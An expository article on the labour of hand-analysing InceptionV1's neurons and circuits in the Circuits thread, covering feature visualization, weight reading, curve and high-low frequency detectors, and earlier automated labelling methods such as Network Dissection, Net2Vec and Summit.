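# The labour cost of analysing InceptionV1 circuits by hand, and the case for automated interpretability

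## InceptionV1 and what it means to analyse it by hand

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that aims to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its units and the learned numbers, or weights, that connect them. Much of the field's early work focused on InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers at Google described in 2014. Starting in 2018, a small group around Chris Olah, based at OpenAI by 2020, went through this network unit by unit and recorded what each unit seemed to respond to and how the units built on one another.

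In 2020 the group invited others to join. The Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online machine learning journal Distill, opened with the question of what would happen if people simply went through the model neuron by neuron, trying to understand each one and its connections. By the thread's count, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 distinct neurons, a large number "but still on a scale that a group effort could attack". Whether that was reasonable depends on what it takes to understand one neuron and what people have to do after that.

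### The network and its neurons

InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, classifies photographs. It takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled pictures. *SUMMIT* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports a top-5 accuracy of 89.5%, which is the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five most probable.

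The network is small. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it to run cheaply, and the parameter counts in their layer table add up to about 6.8 million. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey, rounds this to 7 million and gives 60 million for AlexNet, the network that had won the ImageNet competition two years earlier. (Szegedy and colleagues claimed twelve times fewer parameters than AlexNet; these figures make it about nine.)

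Most of InceptionV1's 22 layers are inside nine inception modules. Each module sends its input down four parallel branches. Three of them end in filters that cover 1×1, 3×3 or 5×5 positions, and the fourth pools neighbouring values before applying a 1×1 filter. The module then stacks the four results into one output. In order from input to output, researchers call the modules mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. Three ordinary convolutional layers come before the modules.

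Because the network is convolutional, it has far fewer neurons to study than the number of values it computes for an image. A filter is a small block of weights that the network slides across the whole image, computing the same thing at every position. For each photograph, mixed3b produces a 28×28 grid of values in each of 480 channels, or 376,320 values in all. The 784 values in one channel all come from the same weights, so anyone who understands a curve detector in one part of the picture understands it everywhere. The circuits researchers therefore count a channel as one neuron, which reduces roughly 1.2 million values across the nine modules to 5,488 neurons.

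The thread gives a round figure of 10,000 without a breakdown. Using Szegedy and colleagues' table, adding the first three layers and the intermediate filters inside the modules gives 7,280, and the 1,000 output classes bring the total to 8,280. The difference does not affect the argument about labour.

### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

Most of the vocabulary comes from the essay that opened the thread, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). *Zoom In* defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, which gives one number for each image. In practice the word means a property of the image that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. That part is often a single neuron, but it can also be a "direction", a weighted combination of neurons in one layer.

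A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. In one InceptionV1 circuit, a car detector in mixed4c takes positive input from window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and from wheel detectors in the lower part.

Some neurons are hard to analyse this way. Neuron 55 in mixed4e, written 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such a neuron polysemantic because it responds to unrelated things. They looked for a shared cause, such as a curve or sheen common to cats and cars, but found evidence that the neuron responds separately to eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny bonnets. A neuron can respond to several kinds of image without being polysemantic. For example, another neuron in the network fires for dog heads facing either left or right, which are two cases of the same thing.

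Polysemantic neurons make analysis by hand harder, especially when they connect to each other. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. These neurons don't seem to be accidents of training. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in mixed4c, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suspect that it saves neurons, since a network can use one neuron for two things that rarely appear together.

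The definition of a polysemantic neuron has since become stricter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, requires that the neuron respond strongly to two distinct concepts and that changing its activation also change the model's behaviour on both. The survey also describes a shift from studying single neurons to studying features that other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, extract from many neurons at once.

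### The first job: describing what a neuron responds to

Olah, in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, compares an unanalysed network to a program in which every variable has lost its definition. He divides reverse engineering into two "not at all easy" steps: understanding all the neurons correctly, then understanding the weights that connect them. The order matters because a weight between two unidentified neurons is only a number. He also asks how researchers know that they are not fooling themselves, and answering that is a third task. Describing neurons, explaining weights and checking the explanation call for different tools, and a method can automate one while leaving the others to people.

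Researchers rely mainly on two kinds of picture to describe neurons. The simpler kind is the dataset example. A program runs the network over a large collection of images, records how strongly a chosen neuron fires on each, and shows the images with the strongest responses. It can also show images on which the neuron fires weakly or hardly at all.

Feature visualization produces an artificial image instead. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise, calculate how a small change to each pixel would alter the neuron's activation, change the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeat. Without constraints, this produces an image full of fine-grained static that activates the neuron but looks like nothing recognisable. Researchers therefore penalise fine-grained noise, or shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly between steps so that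 only robust patterns survive. Some use a second model to restrict the search to realistic images. This gives the prettiest results, but researchers can't fully tell which parts of the picture came from the neuron and which from the second model.

Feature visualizations are valuable because they give evidence about what causes a neuron to fire. Everything in the final image is there because it made the neuron fire more, whereas dataset examples show only what tends to be present when the neuron fires. Neuron 3b:379, in mixed3b, detects curves, but many of the photographs that activate it most strongly contain clocks. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh et al., 2020) warns that a reader of those photographs could mistake it for a clock detector. Similarly, photographs of dogs cannot settle whether neuron 4b:409 responds to dog heads, to snouts or to a texture of fur found only on heads. Its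 visualization shows snout, eyes and fur in their proper arrangement, which Olah takes as evidence that it responds to dog heads.

Dataset examples can also suggest different meanings for a neuron depending on the dataset, as researchers have found in language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examines one neuron in BERT, an early language model. The sentences that most strongly activated it looked like song titles in one collection, had nothing to do with songs in Wikipedia, and suggested yet another meaning in a collection of books. Many other neurons behaved similarly.

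Feature visualization has its own limitations, however. It usually returns one extreme stimulus, and a neuron may respond to several. For neuron 143 in mixed4a, the basic procedure produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that had to differ from one another, some had no eyes, so fur texture was a better description. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. The stimulus that activates a neuron most can also be unrepresentative of those that activate it less. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) retells a thought experiment about a neuron that responds to random noise, for which the "optimal" image might be a plain grey square.

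*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compares how well feature visualizations and dataset examples help people predict what activates a neuron in InceptionV1. Ten participants looked at reference images for a neuron and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They chose correctly 82% of the time with feature visualizations and 92% with dataset examples, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered almost four seconds faster on average with dataset examples. A second experiment found no significant difference between experts and lay people, so at least this part of the work does not seem to need an expert.

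The test somewhat favours the photographs. People have to predict the neuron's responses to other photographs, not explain what causes them. Those photographs come from the same dataset and from the extremes of the neuron's range, so they are close to what dataset examples already show.

Feature visualizations are also open to some doubt. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a good visualization of a cat neuron should activate much the same units on its way through the network as real cat photographs do. In unmodified networks, they found that visualizations and natural images are processed along largely different paths. They still regard the method as useful for studying individual units, but their result undermines the step from "this image excites the neuron" to "this is how the network handles natural images".

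Researchers still use feature visualization and have tried to fix its flaws. Older methods often produce artefacts and repeated patterns, so *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) steers the optimisation with statistics from real images. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes feature visualization as the technique researchers typically need to find out what a vision feature means.

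Software makes both kinds of picture automatically. The manual work was comparing the images, deciding what they had in common, describing it in words, and noticing when one description did not cover them all.

### The second job: explaining the weights

Once the neurons have descriptions, the weights between them can start to mean something. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, set out the bookkeeping. The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input neuron and output neuron. Choose one input neuron and one output neuron, and what remains is a small grid of numbers. For a 5×5 filter, the output neuron's value at position (x, y), before the network sets negative values to zero, is

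$$z(x,y) = b + \sum_{c}\sum_{i=-2}^{2}\sum_{j=-2}^{2} W_c[i,j]\,a_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

where $a_c$ is the activation of input neuron $c$, $W_c$ is the 5×5 grid that links it to the output neuron, and $b$ is a constant. A positive number in the grid means that the input neuron raises the output neuron's value by firing at that spot. A negative number means that it lowers it.

*Zoom In* describes one such grid, which connects an early, cruder curve detector to a full curve detector in mixed3b that prefers the same orientation. The strong positive weights among the 25 lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around the arc are slightly negative or close to zero. So the later neuron adds up evidence, at each point along its curve, that a smaller piece of curve there runs in the right direction. If the input is instead an early detector of the opposite orientation,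 the weights along the arc are negative, because a piece bending the wrong way counts against the curve. The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detectors. Together, these grids form a procedure for detecting curves that people can read, even though nobody programmed it.

That reading covers one grid. According to Szegedy and colleagues' table, mixed3a passes 256 neurons to mixed3b, whose 5×5 branch has 96. Each input-output pair has its own grid, so this branch alone has 24,576. Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights and leave out the long tail of small ones, and they do not know how much of the explanation is in that tail.

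The grids are also slightly artificial. Inside the branch, the network reduces its input to fewer channels and then applies the 5×5 filter. Researchers multiply the weights of the two steps to get one grid per pair, ignoring that the network discards negative values between the steps. This shortcut usually makes the structure clearer, but it can mislead. For example, some boundary detectors respond to a change between fine and coarse texture, in either direction. When the weights are multiplied across two layers, the two cases cancel, and fine texture seems to have no influence on these neurons, even though it excites or inhibits them depending on the context.

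### The third job: checking that the explanation is true

A plausible description of a neuron, or a plausible account of its weights, can be wrong. Cammarata and colleagues separate several claims implied by a statement such as "this neuron detects curves". One is that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that tends to accompany curves. Another is that it responds to curves in general, whatever their colour, brightness or radius. A third, purity, is that it has no other meaningful function. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. For instance, artificial drawings of curves can test generality, but a neuron that passes the test could still respond to something nobody thought to draw.

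A more demanding test for circuits is that someone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Olah and colleagues think this makes claims about circuits falsifiable. Olah reports one case in which researchers removed a detector for right-facing heads with necks, and the network then misclassified animals that faced right. Researchers can also rebuild a circuit from the explanation alone. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of artificial curve neurons by hand and found that the artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

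Even a correct account of a neuron doesn't show how much that neuron matters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* warns that pictures of single neurons encourage the belief that each neuron is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task, or that its behaviour is typical of the network. Looking at the images that activate a neuron most strongly cannot test either belief.

Some neurons also take much more effort to check than others. A short program can draw curves at every angle and radius. For a dog head, Olah and colleagues suggested rendering a 3D model from different angles. They acknowledged that several of their tests become a lot of work for the more abstract features in later layers, but expected the arguments from weights to remain easy to apply there.

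## Automated labels before the circuits work, 2014–2019

Researchers began using paid workers, and then software, to describe neurons before anyone set out to analyse InceptionV1 by hand. The main papers date from 2014 and 2017 and the circuits project from 2018, so the labour of that project cannot have been the first reason for automating. The earlier papers mostly use "unit" for what the circuits researchers call a "neuron".

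### Paid workers name the units

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied two networks with AlexNet's architecture. One was trained on ImageNet to recognise objects, and the other on 2.4 million photographs to recognise types of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. Networks like these were beating hand-designed vision systems, and it was unclear what they had learned or why it worked so well. Zhou and colleagues give this as their motive, since they thought further progress depended partly on understanding the inner layers, and they don't mention saving labour.

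For each unit, software picked out the 60 images that activated it most strongly and cut each one down to the region responsible. To find the size of that region, the software covered small patches of an image, in about 5,000 positions, and recorded how the activation changed. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then typed in what the 60 images had in common, marked those that did not fit, and assigned the concept to one of six groups, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. The researchers also added three images with strongly negative scores, and workers could not submit their answers without marking all three as misfits.

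About 60% of the units in each layer got a label that fitted more than 75% of their images. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 15 units detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, although nobody had labelled these objects for the network. Of that layer's 256 units, 115 did not detect objects.

Zhou and colleagues do not report how long the labelling took, but it can be roughly estimated. Each network has 1,376 units in its five convolutional layers, and a later paper by the same group mentions three workers per unit. That makes 8,256 annotations for the two networks and about half a million judgements of single images. If each annotation took three minutes, which is a guess, the total is about 410 hours, or a fifth of a person-year. The researchers then matched the workers' free-text answers to a standard list of objects by hand. The workers did not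 need to be experts, but labelling another network would take the same number of hours.

### Network Dissection: scoring units against labelled pixels

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, avoided that repetition by comparing units with images that people had already labelled. They wanted to match units to labels automatically because visualizations reduce a network to images that "themselves must be interpreted". They also wanted to know whether single units carry meaning at all, or whether any random mixture of units would look just as meaningful.

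In November 2017, Zhou, Bau and colleagues added an argument about labour in an extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They objected that the crowd labelling of 2014 "is not scalable to increasingly large networks such as ResNet", a newer and much deeper image classifier. So researchers were already making the labour argument before the circuits project began, though about a different kind of human labelling.

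The method starts from a dataset called Broden, short for "broadly and densely labelled". It merges five existing datasets and contains more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts. Most are objects, scenes and parts of objects, and the rest are materials, textures and eleven colours. For most concepts the labels mark the exact pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to a whole image. Software assigned the colour labels. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

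Software runs the network over every Broden image and records each unit's activation at every position. For each unit $k$ it then finds a threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of these activations exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Each unit has its own threshold because some units fire more readily than others. A unit's activations form a coarse grid, perhaps 14 by 14 values, while the labels have the same resolution as the image. The software therefore enlarges the grid to the size of the label mask by interpolation and marks every pixel where the enlarged value reaches the threshold. The marked area $M_k(x)$ is the unit's mask for image $x$.

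The last step compares this mask with the area $L_c(x)$ labelled as concept $c$. The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator counts the pixels in both areas, and the denominator counts those in at least one. The sums run over the images that have labels of the same category as $c$. A score of 1 means the two areas match exactly. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04, and they name it after the concept with that score. They measure a layer's interpretability by its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

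Suppose a small dataset has 40 million pixels in total. The 0.5% threshold then gives a unit a mask of about 200,000 pixels. With invented counts for three concepts, the scores would be:

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Pixels shared with the mask | Pixels in either area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 300,000 | 60,000 | 440,000 | 0.136 |
| Dog | 500,000 | 50,000 | 650,000 | 0.077 |
| Grass | 4,000,000 | 80,000 | 4,120,000 | 0.019 |

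The method labels the unit a horse detector. Dog also passes the cut-off, but the method keeps only the highest-scoring label. Grass shares the most pixels with the mask but falls below the cut-off, because the mask covers very little of the grass in the dataset.

The size of the mask also limits the score. Even if every pixel of this unit's mask were on grass, the score would be only 0.05, so a strict cut-off would rule out detectors for anything that covers a lot of the picture. But for smaller concepts, 0.04 is lenient. This unit would count as a horse detector even if only about 19,000 of its 200,000 mask pixels were on horses, as long as no other concept scored higher. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units count as detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

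### What the scores showed for GoogLeNet and other networks

Bau and colleagues tested whether single units carry meaning by replacing the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of those units. The rotation they used loses no information, so a network can classify just as well from the rotated layer, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. This suggests that the network's own units are better to label than arbitrary combinations of them, which matters for any project that studies neurons one by one.

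They compared InceptionV1, under its other name, GoogLeNet, with other image classifiers. Its last convolutional layer had more unique detectors than AlexNet's but fewer than those of VGG-16 and ResNet-152. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising several objects. In the extended paper, Zhou and colleagues placed a fifth network, DenseNet-161, between ResNet and VGG. They acknowledged that counting unique detectors may favour large networks, and VGG came first when they divided the count by the number of units.

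A single label can omit some of what a unit responds to. In layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, unit 225 responded to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues describe these as generalisations of a concept. Olah's group later found the neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs in the same layer of the version trained on ImageNet. A method that keeps only the top label would give that neuron one name and would not show that it had other meanings.

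Bau and colleagues compared their automatic labels with the human descriptions from 2014. Workers saw 15 images for a unit of the scene-trained AlexNet, with the most active regions highlighted, and voted on whether a given phrase described most of them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human ones in the last convolutional layer, and 37% and 82% in the first. In the extended paper's breakdown by type of concept, automatic labels in the last layer did slightly better than human ones for scenes, at 86% against 81%, but much worse for textures, at 39% against 96%. Some pairs of labels described the same unit differently, as when a person wrote "horizontal lines" and the software chose "crosswalk".

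These figures cover only the 882 units, out of 1,376, for which workers had accepted a human description. The comparison therefore leaves out the units that people found hardest to describe, and does not show whether the software did any better on them.

### Limits of the method, and two attempts to fix them

Network Dissection still relied on human labour, but people had to label the source images of its dataset, Broden, only once, pixel by pixel for most concepts. After that, anyone could label the units of any convolutional network with no further human work, which greatly reduced the work of comparing many networks. However, the method could only use a fixed vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues note that a unit may detect something missing from Broden, such as the corner of a room. A unit for the leg of a wooden stool may also fail to get a label, since it covers too little of the pixels labelled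 "chair". Two later methods, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect, loosened this restriction.

The labels also depend on the threshold. The extended paper describes one unit that responds selectively to paintings and another that responds to horses. Lowering the threshold to include weaker activations made "brown" the best label for both. The paper favours the strict threshold because it reveals more specific concepts. This is reasonable, but it means that the label describes only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations.

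Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, objected to this on grounds of accuracy, not labour. They argued that the highest activations favour cases that are easy to interpret and may not represent how a network normally behaves. They also pointed out that a layer usually has far fewer channels than there are concepts to represent, so at least some concepts must be spread over several channels.

Net2Vec starts from a concept and looks for the combination of units that best represents it. For each concept it learns one weight $w_k$ per unit and predicts a mask from the weighted sum:

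$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$ across the image, the bracketed term is 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Setting all weights but one to zero gives roughly the Network Dissection test, so the two approaches can be compared directly.

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, learned weighted combinations of units outlined the concept at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts, and were at least as good at telling whether an image contained the concept for 88.1%. Performance at outlining objects peaked at about 16 units. Individual units also contributed to several concepts. Unit 66 of that layer, for instance, helped with sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it detects the torso of a farm animal. Fong and Vedaldi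 also showed examples from across the range of scores instead of only the best ones. For dogs and aeroplanes, the combined masks made sense for most of the examples, while those from the best single unit made sense only towards the top of the range.

Their results for GoogLeNet also raise doubt about rankings of networks. Its last module did worse than VGG-16's last convolutional layer, which they attributed to the module's coarser grid of 7 by 7 values, against 14 by 14 in VGG-16. GoogLeNet's module 4e, which has a 14 by 14 grid, did better than VGG-16. GoogLeNet may rank below VGG in Network Dissection for a similar reason.

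Net2Vec solves only part of the problem. It still needs Broden, and its masks still start from activations above the same 0.5% threshold, although the second test uses average activations instead. It also overfits when a concept has few example images. More importantly, it shows where the network represents "dog" but doesn't provide a name for neuron 55, which is what someone going through a network neuron by neuron would want. Both methods were still used for comparison years later, for example in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023). Researchers now also commonly study combinations of neurons in their own right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts these combinations and the features of sparse autoencoders as units, alongside single neurons.

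A later version of Network Dissection, published after the circuits project had started, aimed to remove the need for pixel labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) replaced the hand-labelled images with a segmentation model, a network trained to mark which pixels belong to which object. The method could then analyse images that nobody had labelled, including kitchens and churches produced by an image generator. People had still labelled the pictures that trained the segmentation model, and the model's IoU against human labels averaged only 23.4% for objects. The new list has 1,825 concepts, but most of them are the top, bottom, left or right half of an object, and it has 335 object classes where Broden has 584.

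Bau and colleagues tested whether a unit that fires for trees plays a causal role in the network or only correlates with trees. They switched off units in a VGG-16 network trained on scenes by setting the units' output to zero. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Without them, accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Without the 20 most important units, it fell to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy across all the scene classes barely changed.

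This automates part of the third job, checking how much a neuron matters. It also gives some reassurance about low IoU scores. A unit in the same network scored only 9.0% for aeroplanes, but its activation alone separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% accuracy.

### Summit: connecting the neurons of InceptionV1

These methods describe units but not how the units of one layer build on those of the layer before, which is the second job. The Summit system, which Hohman and colleagues published in 2019, automated part of that job for InceptionV1. They built it partly to save labour. Existing tools explained a single image or a single neuron, and they write that inspecting such explanations "quickly becomes tiresome" beyond a handful of images. A user who wanted to know how the network recognises a whole class had to compare many explanations and find what they had in common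 by eye. Hohman and colleagues do not cite the hours spent on circuits, and *Zoom In* did not appear until the following year.

Summit first finds the neurons that matter for each class. For every image, it takes each neuron's highest activation anywhere in the picture. It then lists the strongest neurons in each layer until they account for 3% of the layer's total, and counts how often each neuron makes the list across the class's images.

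Summit next measures how strongly neurons in one layer influence neurons in the next. For each pair, it computes the earlier neuron's contribution to the later neuron's value at each position, which is the inner sum over $i$ and $j$ in the formula for $z(x,y)$ given earlier, and takes the largest contribution as the influence. For each later neuron, it records the five most influential neurons in the previous layer. Counting these over a class gives a network of weighted links. Summit then applies Personalized PageRank, a version of an algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, and keeps the highest-ranked neurons in each layer. The result is a graph for the class, with feature visualizations as nodes and lines showing the strongest influences.

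A workstation with eight graphics processors produced the graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in under 24 hours. The tench, a yellow-brown fish, is the best example of what the graphs can reveal. Its graph contains many detectors for fingers, hands and people, but none for fish or scales until layer mixed4d. Hohman and colleagues checked the training photographs and saw that most showed a person holding the fish. They then looked at the lionfish, which people rarely hold because it is venomous, and found no people detectors in its graph.

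Summit's graphs summarise what happened on a set of images, but they do not explain the weights. Summit counts only the largest contributions, so its graphs are very unlikely to show inhibition, although negative weights help explain how InceptionV1's curve detectors work. Strong activity of hand detectors on tench photographs also does not prove that the classification depends on them. Removing those detectors would test this directly, and later algorithms for finding circuits rely on interventions of that kind.

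The user also still had to do most of the interpretation. Summit shows a feature visualization for each neuron, with ten image patches that activate it strongly, but it does not name the neuron. The user has to work out that one neuron stands for "hands holding fish" and notice that this is an odd feature to use for recognising a fish. Summit also has no automatic way to judge whether a neuron means anything. Hohman and colleagues found five neurons that fired strongly whatever the picture showed, including one in mixed3a that responded to the frame of the image. They checked these by hand in more than 100 classes, then had to exclude them and regenerate all the graphs.

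## The hours spent on InceptionV1 by hand, 2018–2021

While Hohman and colleagues were building Summit, Olah's group was doing all three jobs on the same network, mostly by hand. The group does not seem to have published a record of its working time, but it left a few remarks about hours and months in articles on other subjects, along with notes on who did which part of the work. These allow a rough estimate of the labour and give some idea of where the time went.

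### What the researchers reported

The largest figure comes from *Zoom In*, which uses the phrase "thousands of hours" twice. In the first use, Olah and colleagues ask what would happen if researchers were willing to spend that long tracing every neuron and its connections. Only the second describes work already done. They write that thousands of hours of studying individual neurons had led them to believe that neurons, or sometimes combinations of neurons, are usually understandable.

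This is a loose measure of cost. Nobody specified how many thousands. The phrase refers to studying neurons, so it may leave out time spent on weights, software and writing. It may also include other vision models, although Olah describes the work in his 2020 slides as mostly focused on InceptionV1. The figure dates from March 2020, before the group had published any of its detailed studies.

According to the notes on contributions, the project grew from one person to six. Olah began in 2018 by trying to explain neurons in terms of their weights, and built several tools to do it. Gabriel Goh then worked out the mechanisms behind several more neurons and found the first pattern that recurred across circuits, the use of negative weights to make a neuron more specialised. Nick Cammarata took the work over, extended it to larger and deeper circuits, and studied the curve detectors in detail.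 Ludwig Schubert studied another family of neurons in similar detail. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter built software with Schubert and Cammarata, so some of the labour was programming rather than analysis.

The group divided its time very unevenly among neurons. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) catalogues the neurons in the first five layers. It grew out of Olah's effort to spend at least a little time thinking about every neuron in the network. It warns that while some neurons would get whole articles, many others had received only "a few minutes of cursory investigation". The group spent far more time on the curve detectors.

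### Ten curve detectors: a week that became months

The curve detectors in mixed3b are ten neurons that each respond to curves facing a particular way, with a radius of around 60 pixels. In their 2020 article on these neurons, the researchers wrote that they had estimated that understanding them would take a week but spent months, and conceded that this was an odd amount of effort for a handful of neurons.

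The group studied curve detectors in such depth because researchers disagreed about whether neurons track meaningful properties of images at all. Almost everyone accepted that the first layer contains edge detectors, but many doubted claims about neurons that detect dog heads and cars. Curves made a good test case because they fall between edges and objects and are easy to draw. Since the group was trying to persuade sceptics, it collected more evidence than a catalogue of neurons would need.

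*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors, two of them mostly automated. Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. The ImageNet images that most strongly activated each neuron also contained curves in the expected orientation.

But the strongest examples don't show what causes a neuron's weaker responses, so Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand for one neuron, 3b:379. The images came in equal numbers from each range of activation strength. Without seeing the activations, he sorted them into four groups: curves like the one in the neuron's visualization, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves turned more than 45 degrees away. His labels matched the activations well. The strongest activations came from clear curves, and the most negative values came from curves facing the wrong way.

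The labelling was hard because, after looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata began to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether a faint curve was really in the picture. The researchers therefore calculated how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed to 3b:379, and used the result to make an image of what had activated it. These images revealed faint curves in many pictures where he had found none, so in those cases the neuron seemed to be better at detecting curves than he was.

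Even with this much labelling, the result needs some interpretation. The neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so clear-cut responses are a tiny part of its activity. The researchers weighted each level of activation by how often it occurs, to estimate its contribution to the neuron's average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the average output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That explanation is plausible given the afterimages, but the 55% figure would not be very convincing on its own.

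The third and fourth kinds of evidence required people to design experiments. For the third, the researchers wrote a program that drew curves of every orientation and radius, and measured how each neuron responded. These simple drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for real images. The detectors were also fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations.

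The researchers then considered a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to any shape that points the right way and curves are just one example. To test this, they drew angles and rounded the corners step by step. The neurons responded weakly to an angle when one of its sides lined up with part of the preferred curve, and more strongly as the corner became rounder. A computer can run such a test quickly, but someone first has to think of the rival explanation and work out which drawings would distinguish it from the original.

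For the fourth kind, the researchers took photographs that excited one detector and rotated them. As that detector stopped firing, the next in the family started, which suggests that the ten neurons detect rotated versions of the same thing. The researchers also found neurons that respond to curves in two directions and help fill the gaps between some of the preferred orientations.

### Reading and rebuilding the curve circuit

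The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights, and using them required the group to understand far more than ten neurons. To explain how the network builds a curve detector, the group had to know what the neurons in the four earlier layers respond to. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Olah worked out the first account of how lines and edges combine into curves, and Cammarata filled in the details. Cammarata studied the line detectors closely, found a type that the group called "cliff lines", and traced how the shape detectors gradually take in information about texture and colour. The researchers also looked at the next layer, where neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve detectors as one would expect.

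The last and most demanding piece of evidence was the reconstruction with hand-set weights. Olah wrote a small Python program to fill in these weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, estimates that the circuit has about 50,000 parameters and reports that the network mostly recovered its original performance when the researchers inserted the hand-coded neurons. If parameters are counted the same way for the circuit and the whole network, the circuit is less than 1% of InceptionV1, which is far smaller than a modern language model.

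The reconstruction is strong evidence for the explanation, because a vague explanation would not have been enough to write the program. It does not show that the explanation is complete, because it leaves the many smaller weights into the real curve detectors unexplained.

The researchers did not time the separate steps, but hand labelling cannot account for much of the total. At half a minute per image, which is a guess, labelling 800 images takes less than seven hours. The researchers probably spent most of the months inventing and building tests and understanding the earlier layers. Some of this work did not have to be repeated for the next family. The group credited the study with general techniques, such as using artificial drawings and editing circuits to switch off part of a neuron's behaviour. Some of the work was also optional, including a prototype that used the curve neurons to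 trace the outlines of butterflies in photographs.

Writing also took time. The group started with a single paper and later decided to split it into three, covering the neurons' behaviour, their circuits, and how they compare across models. The article on behaviour appeared in 2020 and *Curve Circuits* in January 2021, about two and a half years after Olah first noticed that the curve neurons formed a family. The thread's list of articles does not include the third. The researchers had initially worried that ten neurons were too narrow a topic for a paper, but by the end they thought a complete investigation would take a book.

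### A second family, with more help from software

Only one other family got its own article. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) studies fifteen neurons in mixed3a that respond when one side of a patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred, as at the edge of an in-focus object against a blurry background. The group had not expected such neurons and was confused by them at first, so they are a better test than curves of whether people can understand features they would not have thought of.

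The researchers again used feature visualizations, photographs, and artificial images in which they varied the orientation and the contrast between fine and coarse patterns. The weights were easier to analyse because software did part of the sorting. The researchers noticed that most of one detector's strong inputs fell into two groups of neurons. One group excited the detector on the left and inhibited it on the right, and the other did the opposite. The same two groups fed all fifteen detectors.

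To check this, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as a sum of a few simpler patterns. Applied to the weights, it produced two combinations of earlier neurons. Visualizations showed generic fine texture for one and generic coarse texture for the other. The researchers then tested both on artificial patterns and found that their responses depended on how fine the pattern was and mostly not on its orientation. Each high-low frequency detector uses one combination on one side and the other on the opposite side.

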